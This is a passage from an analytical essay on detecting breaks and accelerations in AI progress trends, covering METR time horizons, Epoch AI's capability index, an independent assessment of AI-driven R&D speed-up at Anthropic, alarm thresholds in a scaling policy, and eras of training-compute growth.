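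Later models allow a better test. An S-curve reaches half of its ceiling at its inflection point. In the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduces, the record was 91 minutes in April 2025 and 110 minutes in July, so an inflection in June implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the sample, had a horizon of 289 minutes, but its interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes was too wide to rule out that ceiling on its own. METR has since put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised some estimates, but not by nearly enough to make a three-hour ceiling plausible.

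The model with two components is harder to judge, because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, but both were too low well before then. At one doubling every seven months, the 162-minute time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 would grow to just under six hours by July, half of what Opus 4.6 had reached in February. The estimated inflection date therefore deserves little trust, since a fit to the newer data would almost certainly move it later, though reasoning may still level off at some point. The general idea that progress is a series of S-curves is also hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any continued growth by adding another curve. To be useful for forecasting, it needs a way to tell in advance when the next curve will start.

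### Forecasts for September 2026

The two slopes that Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 make a simple test possible. The last model in its frontier series was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.99. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra 289 days later, on 3 September 2026, which is 0.79 years. The two forecasts for that date are

$$153.99 + 0.79 \times 15.46 = 166.2$$

with the slope after the break, and

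$$153.99 + 0.79 \times 8.34 = 160.6$$

with the slope before it. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The newer slope was off by about one point and the older one by more than six.

One can also fit complete curves to the 17 points and extend them to the same date. In the discounted lines below, an observation's weight halves with every year, or every six months, of age.

| Curve | Slope in November 2025, points a year | Forecast | Error |
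|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 159.5 | 7.5 too low |
| Discounted line, half-life one year | 12.3 | 162.2 | 4.8 too low |
| Discounted line, half-life six months | 13.8 | 164.4 | 2.6 too low |
| Two-segment line | 15.5 | 166.6 | 0.4 too low |
| Quadratic | 16.3 | 167.6 | 0.6 too high |

The theory predicts this order when the slope has changed a lot and a fair number of observations follow the change. The discounted lines do better than the plain one, but 19 months after the change the old slope still influences them too much. They catch up with time. The line with the shorter half-life, fitted to Epoch AI's newer table, which runs to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises 15.2 points a year and gives 166.0 for 3 September. Epoch AI's own line through the reasoning models gives 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8.

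A single outcome is weak evidence, especially in a frontier series, which stands still between records and then jumps. Up to 1 September, the highest score in Epoch AI's table was still the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5. From Gemini 3 Pro's score in that edition, the newer slope gives 165.2 for that day and the older one 159.6, so the record was almost exactly halfway between them. Two days later the newer slope looked clearly right. The earlier records of 2026 favour it too:

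| Record-setting model | Date | Newer slope | Older slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.4 | 154.9 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 157.6 | 155.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.7 | 156.6 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.7 | 157.7 | 162.5 |

The forecasts in this table start from 153.06, Gemini 3 Pro's score in the September 2026 edition. Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as new benchmark results arrive, and this score is almost a point lower than in the December edition, while GPT-5.2's rose from 152.0 to 153.3. A forecast and its outcome should therefore come from the same edition, but the 166.2 forecast and the 167 outcome do not. Starting from the revised score lowers the two forecasts to 165.3 and 159.7. The ranking stays the same, but such revisions are as large as the gap between the two-segment line and the quadratic.

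The outcome is therefore much stronger evidence against a return to the old pace by September 2026 than it is for any particular curve. Growth since the first reasoning models slightly favours a constant new slope. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, whereas the quadratic implies that the second rate should be more than two points a year higher than the first. But an error of two points in the score of o1-mini or Claude Fable 5 would be enough to hide such an increase, and the intervals for both models are at least that wide. For the end of 2027, the two-segment line forecasts 187 and the quadratic 194, a difference of about one and a half doublings of the time horizon at five points per doubling.

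## What can look like a break in AI data

A change in a published AI series can come from how people built the series rather than from the models. Researchers can learn how often this happens by running a break test on artificial data, where they know the true trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes such an experiment.

The researchers simulated models whose capability rose by 0.55 units a year, the average pace of real frontier models since 2023, and then rose faster from a chosen date. The simulated benchmarks got harder at a constant pace. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They estimated the models' capabilities from the remaining scores, fitted a two-segment line to the frontier models and declared an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

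When all models doubled their pace and the noise was moderate, the method found the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection 4.1 times slower on average. The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the series that had none. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

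With so many false alarms, a positive result is weak evidence. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. That would raise a 20% probability to about 40%. The researchers recommend the method only as a flag for further investigation. Its weakness is that it compares two slopes without accounting for how precisely the data determine them, and a slope fitted to a few months of data can easily be twice the old one by chance.

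On real data, the same procedure put a break in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just under the researchers' threshold of 2. Falling just short of the threshold is little evidence against a true doubling, because an unbiased estimate of one would fall below 2 about half the time. When the researchers added the sparse data from before 2023, the factor fell to 1.7 and the date moved to mid-2024.

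### How large a change a short record can reveal

Real frontier series are noisier than the example settings of this experiment, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about one month of progress. The residuals of Epoch AI's two-segment line through 17 ECI records have a standard deviation of about 3 points, or more than three months of progress at the average pace. Part of that spread comes from a few old models with uncertain scores.

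The next table shows how this noise affects a break test. It assumes that the slope changes in the middle of the record and that the points are evenly spaced with independent errors. It also assumes that the estimated change must exceed about three standard errors to count as a break, which is roughly the threshold needed when searching over possible break dates.

| Length of the record | Points | Standard error of the slope change, points a year | Change found half the time, points a year |
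|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9 | 6.4 | 19 |
| 4 years | 17 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 6 years | 26 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 8 years | 34 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI estimated a change of about 7 points a year for 2024, which is close to the smallest change that a test on a four-year record would detect half the time. If growth had risen by half, from 8.3 to 12.5 points a year, the test would have detected it only about one time in ten. Any estimate of that increase that passed the test would also be too large, because it would have to exceed 7.3 points a year when the true change was 4.2. Finding no break in a short AI series is therefore weak evidence that the pace was constant.

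The shape of the trend is even harder to determine. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four smooth curves of ability against time to the results on METR's current tasks: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but the levelling curve almost never reached a time horizon of one month, while the others always reach it eventually. When Moss added the models that METR had tested only on its older tasks, a kink appeared that was hard to fit with a single smooth curve. Moss did not try a two-segment line, because the programs took too long to run.

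### The vertical scale

A nonlinear rescaling of a capability index can change the ratio of two slopes, although changing only the index's zero or unit does not. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year for four years, and that on another scale each point counts for 2.5% more than the one before. On that second scale, growth in the last two years is 1.64 times as fast as in the first two, even though the models are the same.

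Conversely, if each ECI point counted for about 3% less than the one before, average growth would be the same before and after April 2024. The kink would remain, as it does under any smooth rescaling, but growth would slow within each segment. That pattern is hard to distinguish from steady growth with only 17 noisy observations.

The benchmark results don't show which scale is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts scores into capability with an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as one from 73% to 88%. On a straight-line conversion, the first rise counts about one and a half times as much as the second. The two conversions performed about equally well in the paper's cross-validation.

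### Minutes that do not measure difficulty evenly

Time horizons seem to avoid this problem because they are measured in human time. But METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, and allowed the increase in difficulty per doubling to vary.

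The time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty well over the whole range, but only weakly between 2 and 30 minutes, where the fitted curve is nearly flat. A jump in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch like this can produce a false break. Suppose each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds one unit of difficulty, but only a fifth of a unit between 2 and 32 minutes. If AI ability rises by one unit a year, the true time horizon doubles once a year outside this range and five times a year inside it. It would cross the range in under ten months, and a break test would find a sharp acceleration followed by a slowdown. The suspected acceleration took place while the real frontier was passing through the flat range, between GPT-4 in 2023, with a time horizon of about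 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with a time horizon of an hour.

However, the flat range does not explain the acceleration in METR's published figures. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After a simple rescaling, these estimates accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Because METR's method treats the relation as a straight line, it in effect measures ability and expresses it in minutes.

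Nguyen and Fithian's time horizons predict held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, mostly because of models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. The directly estimated abilities are still the better series for a break test, because converting them into minutes adds a bend unrelated to the pace of progress. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation may bend again for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

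### New tasks and corrected scores

The growth rate of a series can change when its makers change the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models had not changed, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because of the changes to the tasks and chance variation between runs.

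Changing the tasks changed the measured growth rate for the same two models. On the old tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, so the horizon doubled every 188 days. On the new tasks, the horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a doubling every 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

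METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, so its longest trend combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. If the new tasks would have lowered the older models' estimates too, the combined series understates growth up to GPT-4 and exaggerates any later acceleration. But the acceleration had already appeared on the old tasks, where the doubling time was 196 days for the whole series, 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024.

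Errors in the calculation can also change a trend's slope. Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty that made the curve of success against task length too shallow. This tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend steeper. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction reduced recent time horizons by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals five or six weeks of growth, which is too little to explain a large break but enough to affect a comparison of two neighbouring models.

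### Benchmarks in the fields that developers train for

If developers and new benchmarks both concentrate on programming and mathematics, an index of AI capability can rise faster even though progress hasn't sped up in any field. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year in programming and by 5 in everything else. If the weight of programming in the index rises from 20% to 60%, measured growth rises from 6 to 8 points a year. An index can also weight fields implicitly. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* counts each benchmark as a whole, so splitting one into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated yearly growth mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units.

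They also looked for signs that developers had tuned models to particular benchmarks. They treated a benchmark as a target if a leading developer had ever reported a result on it, and compared only benchmarks from 2024 or later. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the targets than on the rest, equivalent to about two months of progress at the recent pace. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant.

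Even if the whole gap had opened in the year and a half after April 2024 and gone fully into the index, the acceleration would fall only from 1.95 to about 1.7. The test cannot detect a broader bias, though, because training on programming in general can also raise scores on programming benchmarks that no developer has reported, and then both groups rise together.

### Records and release dates

A frontier series keeps only record scores, so one error can affect several later points. Suppose true capability rises one point per release, from 10 to 15 over six releases, but the first model receives a score of 13 by mistake. The next three models set no record. The frontier series is then 13 at the first release, 14 at the fifth and 15 at the sixth, and growth seems to quadruple at the end. A first model that really was three points ahead of the trend would produce the same pattern.

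An increase in the number of releases can also look like a break, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the model's capability. On average, the highest score among four equally capable models exceeds their true value by 1.03 standard deviations of the measurement error, and the highest among 20 exceeds it by 1.87. If that standard deviation is 2 points, going from four to 20 releases per period raises the record by an average of 1.7 points, even if the models are no more capable. Spread over two years, the increase adds almost a point a year to the slope, and the effect ends when the number of releases stops growing.

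Release dates do not show when developers finished their models. If the delay between completion and release shrinks from eight months to two over two years, the public sees two and a half years of progress in that time, and growth looks 25% faster. If the delay lengthens, growth looks slower. Evaluators' choices can have similar effects. METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure models some time after their release or not at all.

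The models' errors are also correlated because the models attempt the same tasks. Comparisons between models are therefore a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the limits of time horizons. Resampling the models as if their errors were independent also gives the wrong uncertainty for a break.

### The top of a task suite

Benchmark scores level off as models approach the maximum. On the S-shaped curve described above, a model series that gains one unit of capability a year might score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% in successive years. The yearly gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3 even though capability rises steadily. Converting the scores back into capability restores the straight line but magnifies errors in high scores. An error of one percentage point becomes an error of 0.04 units at 50% and more than half a unit at 98%.

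In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR described even its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times. The rest rely on estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 show how unstable the results become. Its time horizon is about 12 hours on all the tasks but just over seven on the private ones, a difference of about three months' growth at one doubling every four months. The gap comes almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 does far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. In another check, METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15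 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks.

When a model scores near the upper limit of what a test suite can measure, its results on a few tasks can create an apparent jump, and a real jump can go unmeasured. An analyst who records METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview as exactly 16 also adds an artificial slowdown to the series.

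### When two indices agree

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* supports its April 2024 break by citing METR's time horizons, whose doubling time had fallen from about seven months to four, a 1.75-fold acceleration. On models held out from the fit, the paper's capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But both measures cover many of the same models, with the same release dates, and both rely heavily on programming tasks. The mathematics index that Epoch AI later compared with the ECI overlaps with it even more, because benchmarks such as FrontierMath enter both.

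Suppose two break tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm 0.25% of the time. If the test statistics have a correlation of 0.8, both do so about 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. Averaging two series whose errors have that correlation reduces the noise only as much as averaging 1.1 independent series would.

Agreement between METR's index and the ECI rules out some explanations for an apparent break, such as a mistake in METR's curve fitting, which would not affect the ECI. A change in release timing or a shift in training towards programming could still explain it, because either would affect both indices in the same month.

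### A procedure for testing

These problems suggest the following procedure for an AI series.

1. Before looking at the trend, fix the scale, the data rule and the rival explanations. The scale includes any logarithm, the set of tasks and the edition of the scores. The data rule states which models count, when the record begins and how to treat values at the top of the suite. The rivals should include a straight line, a two-segment line and at least one smooth curve.

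2. Search for the break date and bootstrap the critical value, as Jaffe and Sherburn did. For a frontier series, simulate all the models, including those that set no record, with errors that are related in the way shared tasks make them, and select the records afresh in each simulated series. Repeating the exercise with a planted break of plausible size shows how often the test would find one.

3. Fit the smooth curves to the same data and report how much worse or better they do than the break. In their data on experimental design, Jaffe and Sherburn found residuals above a single line at both ends and below it in the middle, which steady acceleration would produce as well.

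4. Publish a forecast from every rival and score it on later models, using one edition of the scores for both the starting point and the outcome. The comparison becomes informative once the forecasts differ by two or three times their typical error, which may take a year or more.

5. Repeat the analysis under other data rules: all models instead of records, one developer at a time, an earlier starting date, private tasks only, or no programming benchmarks. Report every version. If the break appears under only one rule, the rule is the likelier cause. If it survives them all, the remaining suspects are causes that affect every version, such as release timing.

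## A test for acceleration inside one AI developer

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal Anthropic records that outsiders normally don't see, to test whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. A series from one developer avoids some of the problems of public series, because a change in the leading company cannot create a break and the series can include unreleased models.

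METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on benchmark scores of internal models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and interviews with about 15 members of staff. Its main statistical result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the forum thread *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay gives the new rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

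Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the interval because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project share this judgement.

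Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis in the following weeks.

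### The starting date and the unreleased models

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is accurate only if the analyst fixed the break date without looking at the scores. The date also determines how much a single strong model affects the estimated slope.

Suppose scores rise by 13.6 points a year, apart from a one-time jump of 5.8 points when a new model is released in March 2026. An analyst who fits a line to a year of evenly spaced scores from October 2025, and makes it meet the old line at that date, will estimate a slope of about 20.8 points a year. That is 1.5 times the old slope, although the underlying pace never changed. After two years the same jump would produce a ratio of only 1.3, because its effect on the fitted slope fades as more scores are added.

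The unreleased models have a large influence because they come at the end of the record. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to the inclusion of new, unreleased models. With an earlier rate of 15 points a year, the two figures differ by about 3 points a year.

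thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the internal models change the shape of the series as well as its slope. Their scores keep rising too steeply for Claude Mythos Preview to have been a single step up in an otherwise unchanged trend, a reading that the public models alone would allow. However, the internal models are not far ahead of the public ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates in METR's graph as two released models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which dprkay equates to three weeks of progress at the new rate.

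The analyst also needs to date internal and public models by the same event. If public models were dated by release and internal ones by the end of training, a typical two-month delay between the two events would put the internal models 2.5 points above a trend of 15 points a year, even without any acceleration.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Much of the disagreement about METR's estimate concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a line with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year to eight of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored 1.0 above it, which Anthropic considers within the error of the old trend.

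We would expect this pattern if Mythos Preview gained mainly from its size. If Anthropic's research had sped up generally, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. He notes that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, he estimates that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before.

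A one-off gain and a steeper slope affect later models differently. For each case, the next table shows how far a new model should score above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, assuming that every change happens on the same date.

| Months since the change | Jump of 5.8 points | Doubled slope | Jump of 5.8 points and a slope 1.4 times as steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
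| 5 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| 18 | 5.8 | 20.4 | 14.0 |

A doubled slope overtakes the jump after 5.8/13.6 years, or about five months. A single model released around that time would barely help distinguish the two explanations. After a year the two differ by nearly 8 points, more than twice the margin of error of a typical ECI score, so a few models should be enough to rule out a jump with no change in slope.

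A doubled slope takes longer to distinguish from Ord's combination. The two are almost equal after nine months and differ by only 2.4 points after a year, but by 6.4 points after 18 months. The data up to October 2026 can therefore give good evidence of some acceleration while leaving its size uncertain.

The estimates vary with how the analyst treats the jump:

| Source | Treatment of the data | Acceleration |
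|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR | With the newest internal models | 1.9 |
| dprkay | Jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope from then on | 1.63 |
| dprkay | The same jump, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| Ord | Allowance for a one-off gain | 1.4 |

The fourth row includes a ten-week delay because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and to train the next one with it. A jump with no later change in slope fits METR's graph badly, and dprkay accepts that METR has refuted that explanation. But dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that old pace.

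Later Opus models are also evidence against a pure size effect. When dprkay leaves out the Mythos models, the recent trend rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Opus 4.7 was 4.8 points behind Mythos Preview relative to the old trend, and at those rates the smaller models would close such a gap in seven to ten months. They may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on the outputs of Mythos, a technique called distillation. In that case their faster growth is temporary, and extrapolating from it would overstate future progress.

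METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a figure near two. An error in one benchmark is therefore an unlikely explanation. These checks are less effective against Ord's objection, because most such variations still count the jump as part of the slope. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may well be right, but readers cannot assess the redacted evidence.

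More data should help, though Anthropic's decisions will complicate the comparison. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. At 29 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to 3.3 points, which could make a doubled slope look more like Ord's estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

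### Why the public frontier can look steady

Public ECI records have stayed near the trend that began in 2024. Anthropic's models could still be improving much faster than that trend, because a frontier series shows only the top-scoring model at each point.

Suppose the leading developer is at 150 points and another is at 143, and both gain 15 points a year. If the second developer speeds up to 29 points a year, it catches up in half a year. Until then, the record (the highest score by any developer) keeps rising at 15 points a year. If every model also spends three months inside the company before release, the public record doesn't speed up until nine months after the change.

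*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, finds this pattern in the ordinary ECI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and OpenAI then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company's progress has therefore sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice. The later break is visible without the AECI or any internal model.

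On this view, Anthropic's acceleration may be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a common explanation for the change at OpenAI. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past, and suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up or may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced, according to Rodriguez. Such a check can confirm that Anthropic sped up but cannot identify the cause.

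Future scores can help distinguish the two explanations. If AI assistance is the main cause, other developers with similar models should speed up again, and OpenAI's series should show a second break. If Anthropic adopted a known method late, its pace could settle at the new rate without accelerating further. Under either explanation, the public frontier should steepen if Anthropic stays in the lead and keeps its present pace. From Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026, the record would reach about 177 by June 2027 at 15 points a year, or about 191 at 29 points a year, if AECI and ECI points are similar in size.

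METR lists the AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons implied. His data are weak evidence about Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

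### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute than it did, but the growth of training compute has not sped up in a way that would explain the steeper slope. This finding is less relevant to the jump at Mythos Preview, because a company's total compute can grow steadily while one model receives an unusually large share.

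METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at about that time, but the timing is therefore weak evidence that AI started the speed-up.

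Staff surveys point in the same direction but are hard to interpret. In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put in little effort and a gain for one person is different from a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report, and warned that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

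Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how large the gain would have to be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, so their growth rates add. If software normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, software has to advance three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If software supplies two thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast.

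Software research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three for software, which gives four to nine for labour. She raises this to about ten because easier ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

Her result is close to the 12 that employees reported. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both numbers are rough and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast as normal and software supplies half of normal growth, software has to advance 1.8 times as fast, and the required gain in labour falls to about 3.2, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

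### Alarms set at a doubling of progress

The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety rules as well as for forecasts. According to Cotra, the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold that is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

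In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic at first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, a later filing says that Anthropic has crossed it, based on the present pace and what the company expects from its next models.

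The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty of either number. METR's interval corresponds to a standard error of about 16%. If the true acceleration is exactly 2, an alarm set to go off at an estimate of 2 will miss it half the time. To catch a true doubling 95% of the time, the alarm has to go off at an estimate of about 1.5. If there were no acceleration and the break date were fixed in advance, an estimate that high would occur only about 0.3% of the time. For the whole 95% interval to lie above 2, the estimate would have to be about 2.7.

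An alarm also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose progress runs at 14 points a year, and then that rate begins to rise smoothly by 50% a year. One analyst compares the current rate with the original 14 points, and another compares it with the average rate over the past 12 months.

| Years since the rate began to rise | Current rate, points a year | Ratio to the fixed baseline | Ratio to the past year's average |
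|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 47.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The test signals a doubling after about 21 months with the fixed baseline, but never with the moving baseline, which rises as fast as the rate. The rate would have to grow almost fivefold a year to reach twice the moving baseline.

A moving baseline can also miss a sudden doubling. If the analyst estimates the current rate from the last six months and the baseline from the last 12, the ratio peaks at 1.33 six months after the change, then falls back to 1 as the new pace becomes the baseline. This adjustment helps a forecaster, but an alarm has to keep comparing the current rate with the old slope, so a developer needs separate calculations for forecasting and for detecting acceleration.

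Even with a fixed baseline, the measured acceleration depends on the period chosen. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. With a present rate of 29 points a year, a baseline of 15 gives a ratio of 1.9, while a baseline of 18 gives 1.6. The phrase "before AI contributed much" doesn't specify a cut-off, and a later one can bring months of faster progress into the baseline. A developer can prevent this by publishing the baseline period and its growth rate in advance, and by recalculating the baseline and present rates together whenever the index changes.

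## Breaks in the growth of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It has a natural unit, and its record is much longer than any capability index's. Even so, analysts have disagreed about when its growth changed, mostly because they included different models in their data.

### From one trend to three eras

*AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. The study covered 15 well-known systems that, as quoted by AI Impacts, "used a lot of compute for their time". A 2019 addendum put the doubling time before 2012 at about two years, so the record seemed to contain one break.

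The trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months ended almost as soon as it was published. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, from 31 months earlier. If the trend had continued, compute would have grown nearly 600-fold in that time.

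Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems and divided the growth of training compute into three eras. Compute doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 and about every six months after that. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with AlphaGo, and their compute doubled every ten months.

They did not choose these dates with a break test. The change in slope is much better established than its date, because the data show no jump around 2010 and starting the second era in 2012 instead changes its doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. They preferred 2010 because researchers were already training large models on graphics processors by then, and deep networks were already getting competitive results.

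For the third era, they first picked out the large models by eye, then looked for a numerical rule that reproduced the choice. They settled on counting a model as large if it was at least 0.76 standard deviations above others of its time, on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how separating these models changes the doubling times.

| Models counted | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
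|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| All except the large models | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |
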